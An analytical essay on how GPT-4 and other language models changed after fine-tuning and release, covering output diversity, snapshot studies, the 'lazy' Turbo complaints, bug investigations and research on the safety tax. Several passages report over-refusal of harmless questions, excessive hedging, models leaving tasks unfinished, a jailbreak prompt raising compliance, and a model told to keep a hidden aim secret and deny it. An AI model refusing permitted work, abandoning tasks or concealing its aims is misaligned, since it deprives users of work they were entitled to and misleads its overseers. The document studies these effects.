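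A small $\beta$ means a weak penalty. If a model is equally likely to write any of ten opening lines for a poem, and one line scores one point higher than the rest, fine-tuning with $\beta = 0.25$ raises that line's share from 10% to 86%. The raters may have only slightly preferred it. The model could still write the other nine, but a user would seldom see them.

West and Potts (2025) looked for this effect in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*. When asked for random numbers, the fine-tuned models markedly favored 7. In rock-paper-scissors, they became almost completely predictable in some situations, which makes a player easier to beat. If a player chooses rock 80% of the time and the other two 10% each, an opponent who always plays paper wins eight rounds in ten and loses one, on average. In creative writing, the fine-tuned models tended to produce pleasant but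 less original work. Among the models tested, those that scored better on common benchmarks tended to do worse on these tasks.

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) traces part of the loss of variety to the raters, who tend to prefer familiar text even when it is no better. It also offers a remedy that requires no further training. Someone who asks for a joke about coffee several times will probably get much the same joke each time. If the prompt asks for five jokes and the probability of each, the model produces a wider range. In creative writing, this method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as an ordinary prompt.

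OpenAI had noticed a social drawback of uniform answers before it released GPT-4. ChatGPT shows one response to each query, so if GPT-4 always names the same shop when people ask for the best bagels in New York, that shop gains an advantage over all the others.

Neither study compared the GPT-4 base model with the released GPT-4, so it is unknown how much variety GPT-4 lost. A large loss could help explain why people with early access remembered a better model. Suppose a base model draws a good unicorn in 40% of attempts, and each attempt is quite different from the last. Someone who makes five attempts has a 92% chance of getting at least one good drawing ($1 - 0.6^5$). Now suppose a fine-tuned model draws a good picture for 60% of animals, but draws practically the same picture of a given animal every time. It is the better choice for someone who asks once, but someone who asks five times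 and keeps the best drawing still has only a 60% chance of getting a good one.

### Abilities a model has but doesn't show

GPT-4 showed its ability on the faux pas test only after someone changed the question. Similarly, the fine-tuned models could still produce the rarer coffee jokes when prompted in the right way. A single success after rewording is strong evidence that the ability survived, provided the new wording doesn't give the answer away. Repeated failure is weaker evidence that the ability is gone, because an untried prompt might work.

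Base models also have abilities that their output doesn't usually show, and GPT-4's gain on TruthfulQA after RLHF is probably an example. The base model had probably learned both the facts and the popular falsehoods, and fine-tuning brought out knowledge that it had seldom used. Raters are unlikely to have taught it hundreds of facts that were missing from its enormous training data.

Released GPT-4 still got some TruthfulQA questions wrong. One asks for the surname of an American guitarist and rock singer called Elvis who was the son of an actor. The model chose Presley, but the answer is Perkins, whose father, Anthony Perkins, starred in *Psycho*.

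The distinction may not have mattered much to someone using ChatGPT in the spring of 2023. A person who asked about the curtains and was told that nobody could know had no reason to suspect that asking "which is more likely?" would have gotten an answer.

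## Complaints that GPT-4 got worse after its release

By late May 2023, about ten weeks after the release, many paying GPT-4 users thought it had got worse. They were comparing public versions with each other, not with the early versions Bubeck had seen.

In a long Hacker News thread titled *Is it just me or GPT-4's quality has significantly deteriorated lately?*, the user behnamoh complained that GPT-4 had become much faster but wrote buggier code and shallower answers. Another user said it had once solved complex programming problems and now struggled to change two lines of a ten-line style sheet. Several people suspected OpenAI of cutting its computing costs. One person offered Bubeck's account of GPT-4's unicorn drawings getting worse as an explanation, and another remembered the public model's unicorns getting worse too.

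The complaints continued through June. Futurism's *Touching Grass* quotes a customer who compared GPT-4 to a Ferrari that had suddenly turned into a beaten-up pickup truck. In July, according to VentureBeat, Business Insider reported that the model had become "lazier and dumber" because of a "radical redesign". Peter Welinder, OpenAI's vice president of product, replied on 13 July that the company hadn't made GPT-4 dumber and that each new version was smarter than the one before. He hypothesized that people who use a model heavily start to notice faults they had missed. He also asked for examples and called one of them a bug, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI*.

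### The March and June snapshots

The same month, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) published quantitative evidence on the complaints in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They put the same questions to OpenAI's March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The first version of the paper, in July, had four tasks. A revised version in October added several more and changed the test on prime numbers.

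| Test | Version of the paper | GPT-4, March (%) | GPT-4, June (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this number prime? (500 primes) | July | 97.6 | 2.4 |
| Is this number prime? (500 primes, 500 composites) | October | 84.0 | 51.1 |
| Code accepted as delivered (50 problems) | Both | 52 | 10 |
| Same code with formatting removed | October | 52 | 70 |
| Sensitive questions answered directly (100 questions) | Both | 21 | 5 |
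| Counting "happy numbers" | October | 83.6 | 35.2 |
| Opinion-poll questions answered (1,506 questions) | October | 97.6 | 22.1 |
| US medical licensing questions | October | 86.6 | 82.4 |
| Answering questions by searching Wikipedia | October | 1.2 | 37.8 |

The result on prime numbers made headlines. The prompt asked whether a number such as 17,077 is prime and told the model to think step by step before answering yes or no. Responses from GPT-4's March snapshot averaged 821 characters, while those from the June snapshot averaged about four, the length of "[No]". GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 7.4% to 86.8%, while GPT-4's fell.

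Some disagreement between snapshots happens by chance. Chen and his co-authors measured how much for GPT-3.5 on the opinion poll. Two runs of the March snapshot disagreed on 2.8% of the questions and two runs of the June snapshot on 7.0%, whereas 27% of GPT-3.5's opinions changed between March and June. The team didn't report the same check for GPT-4, but chance couldn't plausibly explain a drop from 97.6% to 2.4% on 500 questions.

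### A test in which every answer was yes

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor responded within days in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published in AI as Normal Technology. They pointed out that all 500 numbers in the July test were prime. A model can score 100% on such a test by always outputting "prime", or zero by always outputting "composite", without checking any of the numbers.

The other half of the test was 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes. Numbers with a factor below 30 were left out so that the model couldn't take a shortcut such as looking at the last digit. The March snapshot called nearly all of these numbers prime as well, while the June snapshot called nearly all of them composite.

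Suppose a model says "prime" with probability $q$ whatever the number is, and a share $\pi$ of the test numbers are prime. Its expected accuracy is

$\pi q + (1 - \pi)(1 - q)$

With only primes, $\pi = 1$ and the accuracy is $q$, so a change in how often the model answers "prime" looks like a collapse in its mathematical ability. With equal numbers of primes and composites, $\pi = \tfrac{1}{2}$ and the accuracy is 50% for every value of $q$. Suppose a test has 500 primes and 500 hard composites, and each model answers "prime" equally often for both kinds. The March model would get about 488 primes and 12 composites right, and the June model about 12 primes and 488 composites, so both would score 500 out of 1,000.

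Kapoor guessed in Scientific American that OpenAI's later fine-tuning data happened to contain more composite numbers than primes, and that this had changed the model's default answer from yes to no when asked whether a number was prime.

Chen's team then ran its own balanced test for the October version, and the March snapshot scored 84.0%, well above 50%. The two results are compatible because the tests used different composites. Chen's team drew its composites at random. Of the composite numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, only about 5% have no factor below 30, and about two-thirds are even or end in 5. A model that called a number composite only if it was even or ended in 5 would get all the primes right and 67% of the composites, or just under 84% overall.

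That is almost exactly the March score. The match doesn't prove that the March snapshot worked this way, but one of the snapshot's printed answers also suggests it did. When asked about 4,323, it wrote that dividing by 3 gives 1,441 "with a remainder" and concluded that the number was prime. In fact 3 × 1,441 is exactly 4,323, so the snapshot called the number prime even though it had found the correct quotient.

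Narayanan and Kapoor thought the models mostly pretended to check. In the answer they quote, about 19,997, the March snapshot listed every possible factor and then asserted that none divided the number. They said that going through the factors and giving each remainder would be clear evidence of reasoning. The October version prints a second run on the same number, where the March snapshot went through the factors and gave a quotient for each, with a few of the decimals wrong. That comes close to their standard, so "pretended" is too strong for at least some of the answers.

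### Steps that the June model skipped

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish the abilities a model has from those it shows. They concluded that the paper showed a large change in behaviour but no loss of capability. They were right about the July version. The October version mostly supports their conclusion about behaviour but makes the one about capability less certain.

Without the instruction to think step by step, the March snapshot scored 59.6% on the balanced prime test and the June snapshot scored 51.0%. The instruction raised the March score by 24 points but barely changed the June score, because the June snapshot did not follow it.

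The same pattern is clearer in the test on happy numbers. A number is happy if adding the squares of its digits, and repeating this with each result, eventually gives 1. For 19, the sequence is 82, 68, 100, 1, so 19 is happy. The models had to count the happy numbers in a short interval. When asked for a direct answer, GPT-4 scored 27.0% in March and 32.0% in June. When asked to work step by step, it scored 83.6% in March but 35.2% in June, when it usually gave only the answer 1.

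So the June model could probably still square digits, but a user who relied on that instruction got far worse answers. The study doesn't report whether a different prompt would have made the model show its working again.

### Code with three extra marks

The fall from 52% to 10% on programming is the easiest to explain. Chen and colleagues took 50 recent easy problems from LeetCode, asked for "the code only", and submitted each reply unedited to the site's automatic judge. The June snapshot put three backticks (```) before and after its code. ChatGPT uses these marks to display code in a box, but they cause a syntax error when submitted as part of the code.

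Narayanan and Kapoor complained that the study hadn't checked whether the code was correct. The study's October version did check. With the extra marks removed, the June snapshot solved 35 of the 50 problems and the March snapshot solved 26. That difference is nearly twice its standard error, so the June snapshot was certainly not five times worse at these problems and was probably somewhat better.

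It had still disobeyed the instruction, which matters to a company whose software runs the model's code automatically. Formatting also produced the largest improvement in the study, a rise from 1.2% to 37.8% on the Wikipedia test. The program that passed GPT-4's search commands to Wikipedia required a particular format. In March GPT-4 often found the right answer but wrote it in the wrong format, so the program returned an error. The rise therefore doesn't show that GPT-4 became thirty times better at research. A test of simple instructions had a similar flaw. When GPT-4 had to put "yes" or "no" in square brackets, compliance fell from 99.5% to 0.5% in the June snapshot, largely because it capitalized the word.

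The drop on the medical questions is harder to dismiss. The score fell by about 4 points, and 12.2% of the answers changed. If no wrong answer changed to another wrong answer, then out of every 100 questions, the June model missed about 8 that the earlier model had got right and answered about 4 correctly that the earlier model had missed. One would expect modest, mixed changes like these from further fine-tuning.

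### Blind votes

All these tests have the weakness that the researchers chose the tasks. Chatbot Arena, a website run by the research group LMSYS, lets people ask whatever they like. Two models answer without giving their names, and the user votes for the better answer. The site turns the votes into ratings $R$, from which one can work out how often model A should beat model B:

$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \dfrac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$

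LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a December update, rates the March snapshot of GPT-4 at 1201 and the June snapshot at 1152. A 49-point gap means voters would prefer the March version to the June one about 57% of the time. GPT-3.5's June snapshot scored only 6 points higher than its March snapshot.

LMSYS was surprised and suggested that the site's users might have changed over the summer, or that the comparison was unfair because the March snapshot had never been compared with the models added after July. To check, it put the March snapshot back on the site. After 1,000 new votes, the old version was still doing well. I think this is the best evidence that the complaints had some basis, because the voters couldn't see which version they were judging and so couldn't have been tired of it. But people vote for the answer they like, so a model that declines to give opinions and refuses more requests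 will lose some votes even if it reasons just as well.

### Possible causes

OpenAI gave developers the June snapshot on 13 June and switched the general name "gpt-4" to it on 27 June, according to its *Function calling and other API updates* (2023). The Hacker News thread and many of the forum posts came earlier, and they were mostly about ChatGPT, which OpenAI adjusted separately and regularly. The study by Chen and his co-authors therefore can't explain the first wave of complaints unless ChatGPT got something like the June model before developers did.

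GPT-4's June snapshot was more cautious than the March one. It answered 5 of 100 sensitive questions directly, down from 21 in March. When the researchers wrapped the same questions in a popular prompt for getting round a model's refusals, it answered 31%, down from 78%. Its refusals also shrank from a paragraph of explanation to a sentence. Kathleen McKeown, a computer scientist at Columbia University, suggested in Scientific American that limits on what the model may say could also have led to shorter answers about primes. That is possible, but nobody has shown it. GPT-3.5 became a little less cautious over the same months and much better on the all-prime test, but this is weak evidence of a trade-off between caution and accuracy, because in March it tended to write "No" first and then work out correctly that the number was prime.

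OpenAI announced that it had trained the June models to call functions in other software. Practice at writing these short commands could well make a model terser elsewhere. This explanation is also a guess, but it accounts for a four-character answer at least as well as safety training does.

GPT-4 became faster, and many users inferred that OpenAI had replaced it with a model that was cheaper to run. OpenAI had a motive, since demand was high and subscribers paid a flat fee. Speed is poor evidence of a replacement, though, because extra hardware would also speed up responses, and a model that writes less finishes sooner. OpenAI denied degrading GPT-4, and Zaharia confirmed that the study didn't suggest it had done so deliberately. No public measurement from 2023 settles whether OpenAI switched to a cheaper model.

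The change in formatting explains most of the reported sharp drop in programming performance, and it would have suddenly broken some developers' software. It doesn't explain complaints from people using ChatGPT, who would have seen the formatting marks displayed as a neat box around the code.

**Users noticing more faults.** Willison (2023), in *20th July 2023*, agreed with Welinder and thought the novelty had worn off. Chance would add to this impression. If an unchanging model succeeds at 80% of someone's tasks, it will still fail at least four out of ten about one time in eight, so among millions of users, many will have a bad run. But this can't explain the change in the snapshots, which anyone with an API account could reproduce. Willison thought the bigger story was OpenAI's lack of proper release notes.

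On 20 July, a week after Welinder's denial, OpenAI acknowledged that although most of its measurements had improved, "there may be some tasks where the performance gets worse". It also postponed retiring the March snapshot, which it had planned to do in September. This helped developers, who could specify which version they wanted, but not ChatGPT subscribers.

The general API names remained a problem for researchers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a later study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

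### The "lazy" GPT-4 Turbo

A second wave of complaints came in late 2023. Users said that the model left tasks unfinished or refused to do them, and they usually called it "lazy". OpenAI had introduced GPT-4 Turbo that November as both cheaper and more capable, and the lower price revived the suspicion about costs.

Blind votes contradicted the complaint. GPT-4 Turbo led the Chatbot Arena table in December with a rating of 1217, which implies that voters would prefer it to the June snapshot about 59% of the time. In *How does GPT-4 Turbo do so well?*, endolith found this baffling because the model seemed vaguer and less obedient than its predecessor, and wondered whether people tried different kinds of prompts on the voting site. This is plausible, since someone comparing two chatbots for fun will often ask a short question, while laziness shows up in longer tasks, such as when a model has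 to rewrite four hundred lines of code and stops after sixty with a note to fill in the rest. GPT-4 Turbo could easily have been better at short questions and worse at long tasks.

In January 2024 OpenAI released a new GPT-4 Turbo preview. The company said that the model completed tasks such as writing code more thoroughly and was meant to reduce "laziness" (Tecknowloggy, 2024). OpenAI didn't explain what it had changed. But by releasing a version meant to fix the fault, it more or less accepted that the fault existed, which is further than Welinder had gone in July.

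### Two companies that looked for the cause

OpenAI never published a full account of what happened to GPT-4 in 2023. Later cases involving other products give some idea of what one might contain.

Anthropic has published two accounts of such complaints. Users complained about its Claude models in August and early September 2025, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the company found three separate faults in the systems that run them. At the worst hour, one of them affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Willison's *Anthropic* quotes a passage in which the company said it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load.

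The 2026 case is more instructive. For about six weeks, users of Claude Code, a tool in which Claude edits and runs programs, reported that it had become less intelligent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces this to three changes:

- On 4 March it lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because long pauses made the program look frozen. It reversed this on 7 April.
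- On 26 March it introduced a bug. The tool was supposed to clear Claude's old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour, but then went on clearing it at every turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen to do what it was doing. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April it added an instruction to keep final answers under 100 words unless the task needed more. One evaluation later showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

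Users were right that the product had got worse, but the models themselves hadn't changed, and developers who used them through the API saw none of this. The complaints looked inconsistent because the changes reached different people at different times, and Anthropic's own tests didn't reproduce the problems at first.

The first of the changes also resembles what GPT-4's users suspected in 2023. Anthropic gave up some quality for speed and lower usage, announced the change inside the program, and could still truthfully say that it never intentionally degrades its models. Welinder's denial was also about the model, so it did not rule out a change to ChatGPT's hidden instructions or settings. I would look there first for the cause of the complaints in May.

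An investigation can also miss faults. In October 2025, OpenAI's team for Codex, its programming agent, looked into similar complaints. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reports that the team found no single large cause, only shifts in behaviour and several smaller faults. In January 2026 an outside developer, Fitch, reported another fault. Codex had been running some commands without the user's environment settings, which could make them fall back to something slower with no error message. This fault had been in the released program since 1 October, so it was there throughout the investigation.

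## What safety training costs in models that can be studied openly

GPT-4 is out of service and OpenAI never released its intermediate versions, so the best evidence about what safety training does to a model comes from other models. Researchers call the ability a model loses through alignment training an alignment tax, or a safety tax when they attribute the loss to the safety part of that training. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) reported that modest interventions didn't harm large models. A few months later, OpenAI found an alignment tax in a model that it hadn't trained to refuse anything.

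### InstructGPT's losses and OpenAI's remedy

OpenAI made InstructGPT by fine-tuning GPT-3 in the same three steps it later used on GPT-4. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to plain GPT-3's in 85% of comparisons. But reinforcement learning lowered the model's scores on SQuAD and DROP (questions about a passage of text), HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending for a description) and French-to-English translation.

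Refusals can't explain these losses. During training OpenAI put helpfulness first, and the finished model usually obeyed even harmful requests.

The narrowness of the training data is a more likely cause. More than 96% of it was in English, and classification and question answering made up only about 18% of what customers used the models for. A model uses the same weights for every task, so an adjustment that improves its product descriptions can also damage its French. If no request in the training set involves French, the damage doesn't lower the reward, so training gets no signal to undo the change.

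OpenAI's remedy was to mix ordinary next-word training back in. The program then maximised a combined objective:

$E\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \dfrac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, E\left[\log \pi_{\text{new}}(z)\right]$

$r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to request $x$. The term with $\beta$ is RLHF's usual penalty for diverging from the starting model. The last term gives the model credit for accurately predicting $z$, a passage from GPT-3's original training data.

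OpenAI set $\beta$ to 0.02, which is a weak penalty. Making an answer a hundred times as probable lowers its reward by 0.02 × 4.6, or about 0.09 points. OpenAI also set $\gamma$ to 27.8 and used eight passages of ordinary text for every practice answer.

The mixture reduced the performance drops on every test and raised the model's HellaSwag score above GPT-3's, though the model still trailed GPT-3 on SQuAD, DROP and translation. Raters liked the answers about as much as before. OpenAI also tried raising $\beta$, but this lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored the SQuAD or DROP scores. One probable reason is that the penalty covers only customers' requests. A larger $\beta$ therefore restricts the model on the requests where OpenAI wanted it to change, and protects its French only indirectly.

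InstructGPT also hedged too much. OpenAI had told its raters to reward humility about uncertain matters, and it suspects that the reward model learned to score hedged answers higher. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT began by saying that nobody could accurately predict it, and said only at the end that the pumpkin would be obliterated. GPT-3 had answered that a pumpkin is a strong magnet. Mixing in pretraining text wouldn't fix the hedging, because InstructGPT hadn't forgotten the answer.

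### Larger models lost less

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) did include safety data. The researchers collected one set of human judgements about helpfulness and another about harmful answers, and used both to train Anthropic's models, the largest with 52 billion parameters.

Bai and colleagues averaged the models' scores on seven standard tests. The small models got worse after RLHF. The two largest, with 13 and 52 billion parameters, did better than before when the prompt contained no examples, and equally well when it did. They think this is partly because larger models forget less when they learn something new, and they warn that experiments on small models alone could be misleading.

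Size can't be the whole explanation, because InstructGPT's largest version had 175 billion parameters and still lost ability. The two companies also used different tests. Of the tests on which OpenAI had reported a loss, Anthropic's seven included only HellaSwag and left out translation, SQuAD and DROP. A large model could easily show no loss on Anthropic's tests but still show one on OpenAI's. GPT-4 doesn't fit Anthropic's pattern very well, since its base model led by the most on medical questions when the prompt had no examples.

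Neither experiment separates the effect of safety training from that of helpfulness training. Anthropic compared the raw models with ones trained on judgements of both helpfulness and safety, so a gain from the helpfulness data could have hidden a loss from the safety data.

### Refusals added to a finished model

Reasoning models with public weights made a cleaner test possible, because researchers can train a finished model further on safety examples alone. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) did this with s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained to write long chains of thought. The team trained it for five passes on 1,000 harmful requests paired with safe replies.

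The researchers tried safety training with two sets of replies. In DirectRefusal, which they made, every reply has the same short piece of "thinking" followed by a refusal. In SafeChain, an existing set, each reply has a long passage of reasoning before the answer. The table gives scores on a school mathematics competition (AIME), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and harder mathematics problems (MATH-500), along with the share of 1,000 harmful requests that got a harmful answer.

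| Stage of training | AIME 2024 (%) | GPQA (%) | MATH-500 (%) | Average (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| Then DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| Then SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

Training on short refusals nearly halved the model's average score and left it worse at all three subjects than it had been before its reasoning training. Chance can't explain that drop, since the model gave 214 fewer correct answers on MATH-500 alone. The AIME figures are less reliable because the test has only 30 problems, so SafeChain's ten-point drop there is a difference of three problems.

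Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training, but the results from their other two models fit that conclusion less well. After SafeChain training, a 32-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, scored only about one point lower on GPQA. A third model, LIMO, lost eight points on GPQA after the same training and gave harmful answers slightly more often than before (30.5%, up from 29.5%). If making a model safer simply meant making it less able, one would expect the two changes to match more closely.

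The experiment also lacks a control with the same amount of training on harmless requests and equally short replies. Training a model five times on a thousand examples with identical, brief reasoning may teach it to reason too briefly about everything. The damage would then come mostly from the form of the examples rather than their dangerous subject matter.

### Replies to "Safety Tax"

Several later studies still trained models to refuse harmful requests, but used different methods. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) suspected that the loss of ability came from training a model on text written by another model or a person. The team included Tiansheng Huang, the first author of "Safety Tax".

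They had the model being trained rewrite each example's reasoning and answer in its own words, and kept the original wording wherever a rewrite rambled or commented on the task. On a smaller relative of s1.1-32B, training on the original DirectRefusal data cut average accuracy from 57.8% to 18.5%, while training on the reworded data cut it only to 48.7%. The average safety score was 38.3% before any safety training, 99.5% with the original data and 96.3% with the reworded data.

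The requests were the same in both runs, so most of the original 39-point loss came from the wording of the replies. The rest could be an effect of making the model safer, or the rewording could have been imperfect. Rewording helped much less with STAR-1, another safety set, where accuracy rose from 40.7% to 44.1%. *ThinkSafe* (2026), from the same winter, goes further by having the model generate its own safety data, and reports a favourable balance of safety and reasoning on two families of open models.

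Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, left DirectRefusal as it was and restricted how far training could alter the model. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes each of the model's weight matrices $W$ and adds a correction made from two thin matrices:

$W' = W + \dfrac{\alpha}{r} BA$

$B$ has $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows, and $\alpha$ sets the scale. A 5,000 × 5,000 matrix contains 25 million numbers, but when $r = 1$, only 10,000 numbers determine the correction. Ordinary fine-tuning had changed most layers in dozens of independent directions, whereas earlier research suggested that refusing depends on only one or a few. The other changes were probably unnecessary, and they could interfere with the weights the model uses to reason.

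The restricted training made three DeepSeek-derived models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, about as safe as full fine-tuning did, while their reasoning stayed close to its original level. Some scores fell slightly, such as the 14-billion-parameter model's in coding, and a few rose. This suggests that the trade-off between safety and reasoning is avoidable. It is also some evidence against the idea that training on short replies always leads to hasty reasoning, since these models were trained on the same short replies.

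But LoRA stopped helping when Xue and Mirzasoleiman applied it to an instruction-following model without reasoning training. Their theory predicts this, since under it LoRA protects only abilities that depend on many directions in the weights at once. GPT-4 was closer to that kind of model than to the reasoning models.

### Mixing and its hidden costs

In *SAVeR²*, the newest of these studies, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) returned to InstructGPT's idea. They trained models on safety, mathematics, programming and general questions together, and added a rule for cases where the lessons conflict.

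At each step the program works out one direction of change that would make the model safer ($g_s$) and another that would make it reason better ($g_r$). If the two point partly against each other, their product $\langle g_s, g_r \rangle$ is negative, and the program removes the conflicting part:

$\tilde{g}_s = g_s - \dfrac{\min(0, \langle g_s, g_r \rangle)}{\lVert g_r \rVert^2}\, g_r$

Suppose a model had just two weights, and safety training would change them by (1, −1) while reasoning training would change them by (0, 1). The dot product of these changes is −1, so the program adds (0, 1) to the safety change and gets (1, 0). The first weight still changes as safety training requires, and the second no longer moves in the direction that hurts reasoning. For small steps, this protects only the skills that the reasoning examples exercise.

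A 14-billion-parameter model averaged 73.4% on five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge before safety training, 68.7% after training on STAR-1, and 73.8% after Sun and colleagues applied their new method. They say their approach effectively eliminates the safety tax, which is a little generous. The 0.4-point gain is smaller than the 0.67 points that one more correct answer on the 30-problem AIME would add to the average, and the same model's MMLU score fell by 3.1 points. A 7-billion-parameter model lost six points on one of its two coding tests, and DeepSeek-R1 itself, with 671 billion parameters, fell from 86.6% to 85.3% on MMLU.

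The new method also gave the models extra training in mathematics and programming. A steady average could therefore mean that safety training did no harm, or that it did some harm and the extra training made up for it. The difference needn't matter to a company choosing a training method, but it matters to anyone studying what safety training does.

Reasoning tests also show almost nothing about whether safety training makes a model refuse harmless questions, because hardly any of their questions sound dangerous. Sun and colleagues measured this separately by asking harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. Safety training left most of one model's ability intact but raised its refusal rate on the hardest set from 8% to 65%. Adding harmless examples to the training reduced the rate to 39%, still nearly five times the original.

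Surveys disagree about how general the tax is. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) says in its definition of the tax that safety fine-tuning will "inevitably sacrifice" general performance. It also describes work by Lin and others, who found that RLHF weakened translation, reading comprehension and question answering, and that merging models was the best remedy they tried. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against assuming that the loss is unavoidable, because the evidence comes from particular training methods and tests. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites a study by Hu and others that found only weak relationships between safety alignment and reasoning.

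The experiments favour the second view. The same refusals lowered a model's score by 39 points or by nine, depending on their wording, and a definition that makes the loss inevitable can't explain the difference. Developers may also be able to start safety training before fine-tuning. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding synthetic text about well-behaved AI to the next-word training data had only a marginal effect on general ability.

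### A test on GPT-4.1

OpenAI keeps GPT-4.1's weights secret but lets customers fine-tune the model through its API. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) used this access to train GPT-4.1 to report its own hidden aims. They wrote 770 short conversations in which the model answers a school-level question, wrongly in half of them, and then truthfully reports whether its answer was right.

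Afterwards they told the model to pursue an aim, such as booking only American Airlines flights, during a longer task and to keep that aim secret. When they asked about it, the original GPT-4.1 always denied having such an aim, while the retrained model nearly always admitted it.

The model at first did worse on GPQA, AIME 2025 and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, because it had picked up the habit of answering briefly without showing any reasoning. Its scores returned to normal, with no significant change, only when the prompt told it to work step by step. A tester who left out that instruction would have reported a loss of ability.

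"No significant change" does not rule out a small one. The GPQA set has 198 questions, so a score near 60% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and a two-point loss would be hard to distinguish from chance. Li and colleagues did find that the retrained model was less likely to follow a developer's instruction when it conflicted with a user's request, doing so 61% of the time compared with 72% for the original. They traced this drop to the practice at giving false answers, not to the confessions.

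This training was tiny in scale and aimed at honesty, so it is weak evidence of how training on thousands of refusals would affect the same model. It does show that further training for good behaviour doesn't always ruin the mathematical ability of OpenAI's models.

### What carries over to GPT-4

The same mechanism applies to GPT-4, because it also used one set of weights for everything and human feedback can't have covered every skill it had. Raters' requests would hardly ever have included drawing animals in TikZ, so fine-tuning could have damaged that skill without lowering the reward. This makes the decline Bubeck described more plausible, but it doesn't show that safety data caused it, because InstructGPT lost ability without being trained to refuse requests.

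The sizes of these losses don't apply to GPT-4. The worst losses come from models that had recently learned to reason at length and were then trained on a concentrated set of refusals. GPT-4 hadn't had that reasoning training, and OpenAI spread its safety examples through the rest of the fine-tuning, which is closer to the mixtures that did the least harm. GPT-4's own exam scores changed by a few points at most on average, far less than 30. OpenAI had known about its remedy for such losses for a year when it released GPT-4, but it has published too little to show whether it used that remedy.

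### Filters around the same weights

A company can also restrict a model without retraining it. In June 2026 Anthropic released the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5 for the public and as Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. With Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or copying the model's abilities, and redirect them to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 runs without some of these restrictions.

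Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, states more explicitly that the two share "identical model weights" and differ in their safeguards. Any gap between their scores therefore comes from the filters rather than from a loss of ability in Fable.

Such a filter has very little effect on most users. Anthropic's early figures show no rerouting in more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions, and it says that the model performs effectively as well as Mythos 5 in those sessions. Suppose the stronger model solves 80% of someone's tasks and the weaker one solves 60%. If the filter reroutes one task in twenty to the weaker model, the success rate falls to 79%. A biologist's success rate would be close to 60%, because Fable 5 rerouted most requests about biology and chemistry, including harmless ones.

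Fable and GPT-4 could both seem to users like weakened public models, but for different reasons. Fable's users get a notice whenever Opus answers in its place, and vetted customers can have some of the barriers removed. Fine-tuning changed GPT-4's weights, so no setting could have given subscribers the earlier model back. A filter on dangerous topics also wouldn't have affected GPT-4's drawings of a unicorn.

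Mythos has also had safety training, so comparing it with Fable can't show how much that training weakened the model. Anthropic trained the weights the two models share to follow its written principles, and Mythos 5.1 still refuses many malicious requests. The system card mentions a "helpful-only" version without any safeguards, and says that outside evaluators may test the model with harmlessness training, without it, or both. Running ordinary mathematics, coding and drawing tasks on both versions would come much closer to measuring how much safety training weakens a model than anything OpenAI published about GPT-4.
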